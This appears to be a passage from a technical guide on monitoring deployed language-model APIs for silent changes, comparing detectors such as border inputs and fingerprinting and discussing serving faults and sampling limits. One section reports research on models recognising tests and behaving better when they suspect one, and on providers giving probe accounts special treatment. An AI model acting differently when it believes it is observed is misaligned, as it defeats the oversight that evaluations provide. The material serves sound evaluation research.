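The yearly costs use GPT-4.1 prices and appear to cover one sample per prompt every hour. At that rate, a tester who pays $0.14 a year waits ten hours for ten new readings. Taking ten readings every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

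The first two methods clearly differ in price, but their intervals overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain. Log-probability tracking has a clearer advantage on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was hard for all three methods to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

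### Suspected changes on live services

Chauvin and colleagues used this method for more than four months to monitor the 189 live services mentioned in the previous section. Each service, or endpoint, is one model served by one company. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

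Nobody has confirmed what these changes were. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The alarm threshold was very strict, so most of the 37 detections are probably not due to chance, but some of the changes may be trivial. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

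The method also needs the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. Providers can block requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Questions on which two tokens tie

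Most services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by several of the same researchers, uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model has two or more equally likely first tokens.

A model gives each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing them by the temperature *T*, exponentiating, and rescaling so that they sum to 1. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap *d*, the model picks the first with probability

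*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

Now suppose an update moves the gap by a small amount δ. The probability *p* moves by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ/*T*, while a single sampled token has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the movement and dividing by the variance gives the signal relative to the noise in one reply:

*p*(1 − *p*)δ²/*T*².

When the two tokens tie, *p* is one half at every temperature, so the expression becomes δ²/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. When one token leads by *d*, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly as e^(−*d*/*T*), much faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the signal disappears. *Token-Efficient Change Detection* proves the same result for a full vocabulary and for almost every small change to the model's weights.

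The table shows how often the model picks the first token before and after an update that moves the gap by 0.01.

| Temperature | Two tokens tied | First token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.25% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73% | 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | 100% both times |

Detecting the change on the tied prompt would take about 630,000 replies per period at a temperature of 1, but only about 65 at a temperature of 0.01.

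The earlier advice against running a behaviour probe at temperature zero still holds for ordinary questions. Almost any update changes the model's preferred answer on a border input, but such inputs are exceptional and seldom relate to a behaviour that a tester cares about.

In theory, two scores should almost never be exactly equal. In practice, ties are common, probably because computers round the scores and because server noise can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports from data on 93 endpoints that many services behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it. The cause is unknown, but he suspects that providers have written special rules for zero. A tester should therefore use exactly the same temperature for the reference and every later check.

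### Finding and comparing border inputs

To find border inputs, the tester sends each of a few thousand one-token prompts three times at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. A prompt with two equally likely first tokens gives the same one all three times with probability 1/4, so the search finds three-quarters of such prompts. A fourth attempt would find more, but would take more requests per border input found unless over 75% of all prompts were border inputs.

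With 1,000 prompts, this search found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. With 2,000 prompts, and including models that must reason before answering, the figure was 78%. The search failed completely on two endpoints that hide their reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token the model writes.

Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. Being a border input on one endpoint multiplies a prompt's odds of being one on another endpoint by 2.4 if both serve the same model, but by only 1.07 if they serve different models. The tester therefore needs a separate search for each model and may need a new one after each change, a drawback that *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* also notes.

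The tester then samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference and three times at each later check. Three new samples are too few for the rule the theory suggests, which is to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. An unchanged tie produces three identical tokens a quarter of the time, so at least one of the five ties would set off a false alarm in 76% of checks.

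The experiments therefore use a graded measure, the total variation distance. For two tokens, this is the difference between the first token's share in the reference and its share in the new samples. If the two tokens were equally likely in the reference, the distance with three new samples averages 0.25 when they still are and 0.5 when the model now always returns one of them. Averaging over several inputs makes the two cases easier to tell apart, and five inputs with ten samples each worked better than one input with 50.

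In an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year, the price of 15 one-token requests every hour. The next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs still reached 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

An AUC of 0.9 is not enough to make a detector usable as an hourly alarm. With hourly checks, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and the AUC does not show how many real changes the detector would catch at a rate that low. The live trial therefore counted only lasting changes, in which the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

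That trial found border inputs on 53 of 93 endpoints and checked them once a day for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed lasting changes. One has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company announced this in its changelog, but software that still requested the old name began to receive replies from the new model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection* tentatively links two other changes to another entry in the same changelog, but the evidence is weaker because those two endpoints belong to other companies. The other five changes have no known explanation.

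### Detectors that need more text or more requests

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed, compares whole passages instead of first tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains its usual form. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester adds the average similarity between pairs of old replies to the average between pairs of new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new replies. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution, and the tester uses a permutation test to judge whether it is larger than chance would explain. In Chauvin and colleagues' comparison, one test used ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts, or 250 requests per period.

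The extra text does not guarantee sensitivity. Cai and colleagues used the method to detect when a provider had stored a model's weights less precisely to save money. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter models when every reply came from the altered version. When only a fifth of the replies came from that version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

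The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints* needs 800 short requests for each measurement, or "fingerprint". It converts the first token of every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar tokens close together. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between old and new embeddings minus the average distances within each set. It sums the energy distances over the prompts, computes a p-value by permutation, and accumulates evidence across fingerprints with a betting method like those in the previous section.

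In controlled tests, this monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint, with no false alarms. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The same 800 prompts work on every endpoint, so the tester doesn't need the search that border inputs require.

Replacing one model with another takes fewer requests to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because each model has its own favourites. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. Across 16 recent models, these 250 requests nearly always revealed that one model had replaced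 another. Each test cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models priced. An update to the same model may change its favourites much less, and the paper did not test that case.

Older methods needed far more text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 fictional reviews from each of several OpenAI models on features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. Repeating a general benchmark is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which ran standard tests on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because of the cost, which was $5 a day, or about $1,800 a year.

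### What an alarm leaves open

These detectors can't show what has changed or whether it matters. In December 2025, the monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints* flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Users would have had little reason to care unless the new hardware changed the replies in a way they could notice.

Some services vary so much that the alarm is nearly useless. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of the Kimi K2 model as served by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model served by its developer, Moonshot, triggered none. Miao and colleagues found that a different configuration could also cause their test to reject a service that was still running the right model.

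The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged, because a detector tests only the route that its requests take. A detector that sends a single letter to the developer's API would probably have missed the altered Grok prompts of 2025, which reached users on X. A detector that checks only the first token can also miss changes that appear later in a reply. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by encouraging the model to stop sooner. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and serious embarrassment if anyone found out.

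A company that builds on a model can close part of this gap by putting its own system prompt before each border input. This makes the detector much more expensive, because it is cheap only when prompts are very short. At $2 per million input tokens, adding a 1,000-token system prompt to 15 requests an hour costs about $263 a year before any discount for repeated text. Checking once a day instead of once an hour reduces this to about $11. The company also has to use the same system prompt when it searches for border inputs.

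### A cheap alarm followed by a large behavioural test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first stage that triggers a more thorough investigation. In the running example, the tester would run a cheap detector instead of collecting 100 replies every day, and would collect behavioural replies only on the days after an alarm.

The saving depends on prices. Miao and colleagues list a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for both GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. At that price, one reply costs $0.0032 if each false claim takes 100 tokens and each reply 300. Judging the reply adds $0.00156 at Li's price per call, which brings the total to about half a cent. The original probe's 36,500 replies a year cost about $174. An hourly check of five border inputs adds about $2 a year, but it is possible only if the service allows temperature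 zero and has border inputs.

We assume the detector raises four alarms a year. In the live trials, about 0.9 changes per endpoint per year were detected with log probabilities and about 2.4 with border inputs, so four alarms a year leaves some room for false ones. The table compares the original probe with two versions of the two-stage design. The last column gives the smallest rise from a 5% failure rate that each comparison detects with 80% power, assuming independent replies and an error-free judge.

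| Plan | Behavioural replies per year | Cost per year | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 replies a day, one week compared with another | 36,500 | $174 | 3.8 points |
| Cheap alarm, then 1,400 replies | 7,000 | $35 | 2.6 points |
| Cheap alarm, then 7,300 replies | 36,500 | $176 | 1.1 points |

Both two-stage plans include one extra set of replies at the start as a baseline. The tester has to collect it before the first alarm because the old version may be gone by the time the alarm sounds. The replies collected after each alarm become the baseline for the next one.

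The daily probe could also detect a rise of about 1.1 points, but only by comparing 73 days before the change with 73 days after it. The two-stage design can collect the same number of replies in a day or two, or spread them over a full week to allow for daily and weekly cycles. The second stage is a single planned comparison, like the follow-up test in the previous section, so the ordinary 5% level applies.

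Infrequent testing also allows better questions. With 7,300 replies per test, the tester could use several hundred claims instead of 50, or divide the replies among several behaviours. The provider sees the questions only a few times a year, so they are less likely to leak.

The saving disappears if the detector is too sensitive. With 1,400 replies per test, the two-stage design uses as many replies as the daily probe at about 25 alarms a year. An endpoint that triggers an alarm every week would cost about $350, twice as much as the daily probe. For such an endpoint, the tester could raise the threshold, require the change to last several days, or go back to regular behavioural sampling.

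Some regular sampling is still worth keeping, because a change in a filter, a tool or the app's system prompt may never trigger the cheap alarm. Sending one hundred behavioural probes a week through the same route that users take would add about $25 a year. With the cheaper two-stage plan, the total comes to about $60 a year, roughly a third of the cost of the daily probe. The weekly sample would miss small changes, but it would detect a rise from 5% to 20% within a week or two, even if the border inputs showed no change.

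## What a small probe can say about the whole system

With enough replies, a tester can determine almost exactly how a deployed system answers 50 false claims. Most readers of the result will want to know how often the system goes along with false claims in general, which the tester can't determine by collecting more replies to the same 50.

### From 50 claims to all similar claims

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. The section on sample sizes describes this distinction.

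In the running example, 40 claims never fool the model and 10 fool it half the time, so the claims' failure rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Having only 50 claims adds a standard error of 20/√50, or 2.8 points, which gives a margin of about ±5.5 points at 95% confidence. The table shows the margin around a measured rate of 10%.

| Replies from | Margin for these 50 claims | Margin for similar claims |
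|---|---|---|
| 1 day | ±4.4 points | ±7.1 points |
| 1 week | ±1.7 points | ±5.8 points |
| 1 year | ±0.2 points | ±5.5 points |

After a year, the rate for similar claims could still be anywhere from about 4.5% to 15.5%. Narrowing that range to ±2 points takes about 380 claims, even if each one received unlimited replies.

Comparisons between models have the same limit. NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A tester may be sure that one model accepts more of these 50 claims than another without knowing which would accept more of a different 50.

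The generalized linear mixed model used by Keller and colleagues can narrow the wider margin somewhat. It treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution and estimates the spread from the data. On three benchmarks and 22 language models, this gave similar estimates to simple averaging, with tighter intervals. The gain depends on choosing a suitable distribution, and the usual choice is a bell curve. Forty claims that never fool the tested model and ten that fool it half the time are far from a bell curve, so here the tester should check the fit before trusting a narrower interval.

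The tester can also use the same model to decide what to collect next. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, had the same average score of about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the language models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Collecting extra replies to each question would therefore help a probe built from the fallacy problems more than one built from the table problems, which would gain more from extra questions.

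### Hand-picked questions

The ±5.5-point margin is valid only if the tester drew the 50 claims at random from all the false claims of interest. In practice someone writes the claims, and a writer who follows the earlier advice to use only claims with an undisputed answer will tend to choose arithmetic, geography and well-known misconceptions. Users may more often be wrong about their own contract, symptoms or code, where the model has less information to check their claims against.

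Suppose textbook errors make up 20% of users' false claims, and the model accepts 2% of them and 15% of the rest. Its overall acceptance rate is then 12.4%. A probe made up entirely of textbook errors would give an estimate of about 2%, with an interval that narrows every week but never includes the overall rate.

If the probe contains some claims of each kind, weighting can correct the mix. With 40 textbook errors and 10 personal ones, the raw rate is 4.6%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares brings the estimate back to 12.4%, although most of it then depends on the 10 personal claims. The tester also has to know those shares, which usually requires access to user traffic.

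An outsider can instead draw claims at random from a defined collection, such as false statements by users in WildChat, the public set of ChatGPT conversations. The margin of error then clearly applies to similar statements in that collection, but it doesn't cover how well the collection matches today's users.

### Faults that reach only part of the traffic

Even a perfect set of questions reaches only some of the servers that answer users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving software that made some of Claude's replies worse between August and early September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers began to increase that share, which reached 16%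 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

If a fault affects a share *s* of requests and raises their failure rate by *d*, the overall failure rate rises by only *s* × *d*. A 10-point rise in 16% of requests therefore raises the overall rate by 1.6 points. The number of replies needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so if the variance stays the same, detecting this fault takes 1/0.16², or about 39, times as many replies as detecting a 10-point rise across all requests.

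In the running example, the factor is closer to 30, because replies vary less at a failure rate of 11.6% than at 20%. Detecting the diluted rise takes about 5,900 replies per period instead of 196, or 59 days instead of two. These figures are for the fault's peak, when it affected 16% of requests. At the start it affected 0.8%, which would raise the overall rate by 0.08 points, and detecting that would take about 60 years of replies on each side of the change.

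Users can notice such a fault much sooner than these averages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A misrouting rate of 0.8% per message would be enough to affect 30% of users if each sent 45 messages and the errors were independent. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep follow-up messages on the same server, so some users got one bad reply after another. A probe that starts a new chat for every question would get isolated bad replies, which are easy to mistake for noise.

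The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A probe that sent its requests through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the misrouting.

Dilution matters much less when a fault leaves an unmistakable sign. Another of the three faults sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. If that happened in 0.8% of replies and never in normal operation, a daily sample of 100 replies would include at least one case on 55% of days, and a simple text filter could find it without a judge. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

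Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer misses them. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Later faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

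Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained of worse results in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated for a week and found no single large cause. The team did find smaller ones, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a sampling bug that made replies switch language mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

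The team found the hardware problem by testing each type of machine separately. This removes the dilution, because a fault that adds 10 points on one type of machine adds the full 10 points to a sample taken only from that type. An outsider can't choose which machine answers, so only providers can do this.

Some faults do not affect the route a probe uses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three product changes that left the API unaffected. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The third added a system prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

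Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction. Broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. Even if the running example had gone through Claude Code, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 13% would have taken about 1,770 replies per period, or 18 days.

Status notices usually give less detail. According to a timeline in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), OpenAI spent about 32 hours in May 2026 handling reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. An August notice, copied in IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), describes intermittent incomplete or malformed replies over about 10.5 hours. The probe in the running example would have sent about 44 requests in that time. Neither notice gives the share of requests affected, so an outsider can't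 tell whether a probe should have detected the problem.

### Long sessions

Each question in the running example starts a new chat, but the idle-session bug in Claude Code could appear only in a long one. The Codex team also found that performance fell with each compaction, in which the software replaces an overlong conversation with a summary.

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how real coding sessions affect a model's manner. They copied a session at a chosen point, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", recorded the reply and discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. For example, one model said it had no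 preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

They call the difference "persona drift", but the model stays the same and only the preceding conversation differs. They tried one long session on 23 models, mainly with five questions about coding, and the average score differed by at least 0.30 points for 17 of them. Models from one developer varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 shifting by 0.83 points and Claude Opus 4.1 showing no clear shift. In an extension in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

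The absolute size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions in the collection, the main judge gave an average shift of 0.165 points, but the averages from five judges differed even in direction. Measurements made without a judge support a real change in at least some models. On the long session, four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction, and several models from other companies wrote much longer replies.

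The effect of a long session also depended on the task. When the model kept using tools for the same job, the real session made its next tool call more accurate, probably because the session contained the file names and error messages the model needed. Someone who probed only plain chat could therefore conclude that long sessions make a model worse, even though they help many coding users.

The shift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly, so a probe doesn't need thousands of turns to detect it. The running example could place one of its two daily replies per claim after a stored extract of about 30,000 characters, roughly the length that Ding and colleagues used. At the $2 per million input tokens assumed in the previous section, this would add about $270 a year before any discount for repeated text. To detect drift over time, the tester only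 has to keep the extract the same. The tester needs the filler comparison only to find out whether the session's content, rather than its length, affects the replies.

### Languages and user groups

A change confined to one language is another case of dilution. Suppose 5% of users write in Turkish and an update raises their failure rate from 10% to 20%. An English-only probe would never detect this. If the 100 daily replies matched the mix of users' languages, five would be in Turkish, and the overall failure rate would rise by only half a point. Detecting the change in Turkish separately would take 196 Turkish replies, or 39 days of probing.

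The tester must choose between an accurate average and sensitivity to small groups. Sampling ten languages equally would give ten Turkish replies a day and halve the wait, but the combined rate would then need weighting to describe users as a whole. Testing ten languages also creates ten chances of a false alarm, which requires the corrections described in the section on rare behaviours.

The same arithmetic applies to free and paying users, and to chats with and without web search. A tester with 100 replies a day can't cover every combination. It makes more sense to test the one or two groups where a failure would do the most harm and report the rest as untested.

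### When the model recognises a test

A message that states a false fact with no context may look like a test to a model that has seen thousands of test questions in training. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live service. They chose the questions separately for each model, because wordings that worked well for one could work badly for another.

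The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. An AUC of 0.89 means that a model shown one test and one real conversation would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

These figures measure recognition when a model is asked, which Li and colleagues regard as an upper bound on what it would notice by itself. The figures don't show that recognition changes how a model acts. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to this recognition, which is some evidence that it could.

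If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a probe underestimates the failure rate in real use. This error cancels when measuring drift, as long as the model recognises the same share of the questions as tests before and after an update. Suppose the model accepts 20% of false claims when it suspects nothing and 5% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 20% of the questions, the probe measures a failure rate of 17%. If a new version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 8%, although real users who send the same claims see no improvement.

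A rise of this size is conceivable. Li and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. This result covers one model in one set of tests and doesn't show how quickly recognition changes between public releases.

The tester can check whether the model recognises the probe by mixing the 50 claims with real user messages and asking the model which ones are tests. Claims it picks out need more natural wording or a plausible conversation around them. Repeating the check after each suspected update shows whether recognition has changed, although the model could answer dishonestly.

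The provider's software can recognise a probe even when the model does not. An account that sends the same 50 messages every day is easy to identify, and the provider could send it stored replies, route it to a different server or give it other special treatment. Using several accounts, irregular times and paraphrases held in reserve makes the probe harder to identify. If the failure rate falls on the daily wording but stays the same on new wordings sent from a new account, the cause may be special treatment or leaked questions.

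### Claims tied to the level of evidence

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) conclude from such gaps that any claim about a system's behaviour should state the level its evidence comes from. They distinguish four levels: the trained model, its replies to fixed inputs, its conduct over a whole interaction, and a deployment with real users, policies and oversight.

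Their main argument treats deployed behaviour *B* as a function of three things,

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, such as the system prompt, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, which includes the users and their tasks. Consider two medical services that use the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to it, and the other first makes it ask about the patient's medication and allergies. No test of *M* alone can tell these services apart, although one is plainly safer.

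The logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran 180 conversations with three models under four sets of instructions, and scored from 0 to 2 how far each reply helped the user to check it. Instructions that asked for such help raised the score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. With about 15 conversations per combination, small differences mean little, but this one is large. It implies that a tester can't assume a system prompt will have the same effect on one model as on another.

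They also examined what 16 well-known benchmarks score. None scored whether a reply helps users verify it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. Two trained coders agreed closely on the ratings. The eight criteria come mainly from research on how people work with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that criteria from another field would give a different audit. The result supports the narrow point that adding more benchmarks of the same kind would leave these properties unmeasured.

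A behaviour probe sent through the app that people use tests *M* and *S* together as they are that day, whereas an ordinary benchmark is run on the bare model. The probe's designer still supplies *C*, as 50 isolated messages, so the probe doesn't fit neatly into one level. It can show that a new system prompt has changed the replies to those messages, but it provides little evidence about how users respond or what happens ten turns later.

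### Replaying real conversations

A provider can take the context from actual use. In the OpenAI production evaluations that Li and colleagues describe, a new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations, as in the simulation of GPT-5.4's deployment covered earlier.

Replaying real conversations largely solves the problem of hand-picked questions. If a probe randomly selects 700 conversations in which a user asserts something false, and the model writes one new reply to each, a failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of ±2.2 points. That margin applies to all such conversations in the sampled traffic. A week of the running example gives a margin of ±5.8 points, and only if its claims were a random sample.

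If one conversation in 1,000 contains a suitable false claim, the provider has to screen 700,000 conversations to find 700 suitable ones. At the judge-call price used earlier, screening would cost about $1,100, and the screening model would miss some of the subtler claims. Replaying conversations without screening would yield only about one suitable case per 1,000 replies. In a hand-written probe, by contrast, every question tests the behaviour, but the mix of questions is artificial.

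Replay tests only the next reply, because the user's later messages responded to what the old model wrote. The new model also continues a conversation in the old model's style. Li and colleagues found that the model family that had written a conversation still affected how test-like it seemed after they replaced up to nine of its final messages. Tools are harder to replay than text, as the error in OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking showed. A replay run on separate servers would also have missed Anthropic's routing fault.

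Privacy limits what even the provider can examine. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, and says this kept them from examining the bad replies they needed to find the 2025 faults. Automatic screening that returns only counts would expose less, but people would still have to label some replies to check the evaluator.

Outsiders depend on donated or public conversations. Ding and colleagues obtained their 57 sessions from 29 donors, who consented in writing to each donation, and used software to remove personal details before release. The donors came disproportionately from one professional network, and the three largest contributed 23% of the sessions analysed. Replaying such data gives a good description of those donors but a less reliable one of other users.

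Providers also watch measures such as clicks and retention. Tibo reports that the Codex team related hourly retention to the hardware that served each request, which gave some support to its finding about older machines. But if people enjoy being agreed with, retention could rise as flattery gets worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue more broadly that such figures measure whether a system meets the company's goals, which may differ from the user's.

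### The case for a small fixed probe

A fixed set of questions is still worth measuring, because the failure rate in real traffic can change without any change in the system. Suppose the model accepts 30% of false claims about health and 5% of other false claims. If health claims rise from 10% to 20% of all false claims during a flu epidemic, the overall failure rate rises from 7.5% to 10% with the same model, prompt and servers. This shift doesn't affect the failure rate on a fixed set, because its mix of questions stays the same.

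Many of the errors described in this section also cancel when two periods are compared. An unrepresentative choice of claims affects both periods alike, as does a model's steady tendency to behave better when tested. The margin of ±5.5 points applies to the level in a single period, while the margin for a change between periods depends on how much the change varies from claim to claim, as explained in the section on sample sizes.

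Vishwarupe and colleagues address the related objection that only fixed tests can be repeated cheaply and compared between laboratories. They agree that comparability matters but argue that current practice puts it ahead of validity. They propose comparing models within a fixed set of instructions and tools. A daily probe sent through a real product partly does this, since its questions stay fixed while the whole product can change.

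Detecting a change also supports a broader conclusion than detecting none. If the failure rate on the 50 claims rises and the rise passes the checks described earlier, the deployed system has changed for at least some inputs, and a provider that denies any change is mistaken. If the rate stays the same, the other languages, long sessions and faulty servers remain untested.

A tester can check how well the 50 claims represent others by keeping several hundred more in reserve. After each confirmed change, the tester runs the larger set and compares its rise with the rise in the 50. If the two agree over several updates, the small probe is a reasonable early warning for similar claims. If they repeatedly differ, the tester should replace the 50.

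### Matching the claim to the design

The table assumes that each design collects enough replies to detect the change in question, and that either the evaluator stays the same or the tester corrects for the evaluator's errors.

| Design | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hand-picked claims, daily, through the API | The failure rate on these claims through this route has changed, or has stayed within a stated bound | The rate for other claims, and changes that affect only the app |
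| The same 50 claims through the app | The same, including the app's system prompt and filters | Long sessions, other languages and faults on a small share of servers |
| Several hundred claims drawn at random from a defined collection | The failure rate for that collection, with a margin | How often users make such claims |
| Fixed claims placed after stored long sessions | A change in replies late in sessions like those stored | Sessions of other kinds, and faults triggered by idle time |
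| Separate samples for chosen languages or user groups | A change within each group sampled | Every group without its own sample |
| Separate samples from each type of server (provider only) | A fault confined to one type of server | Routing errors and faults elsewhere in the product |
| Replay of randomly drawn real conversations | How often the next reply would fail in that period's traffic | How conversations would continue, and faults on the live servers |
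| A random sample of live replies | The failure rate in actual use | Whether the system or its users caused a change |
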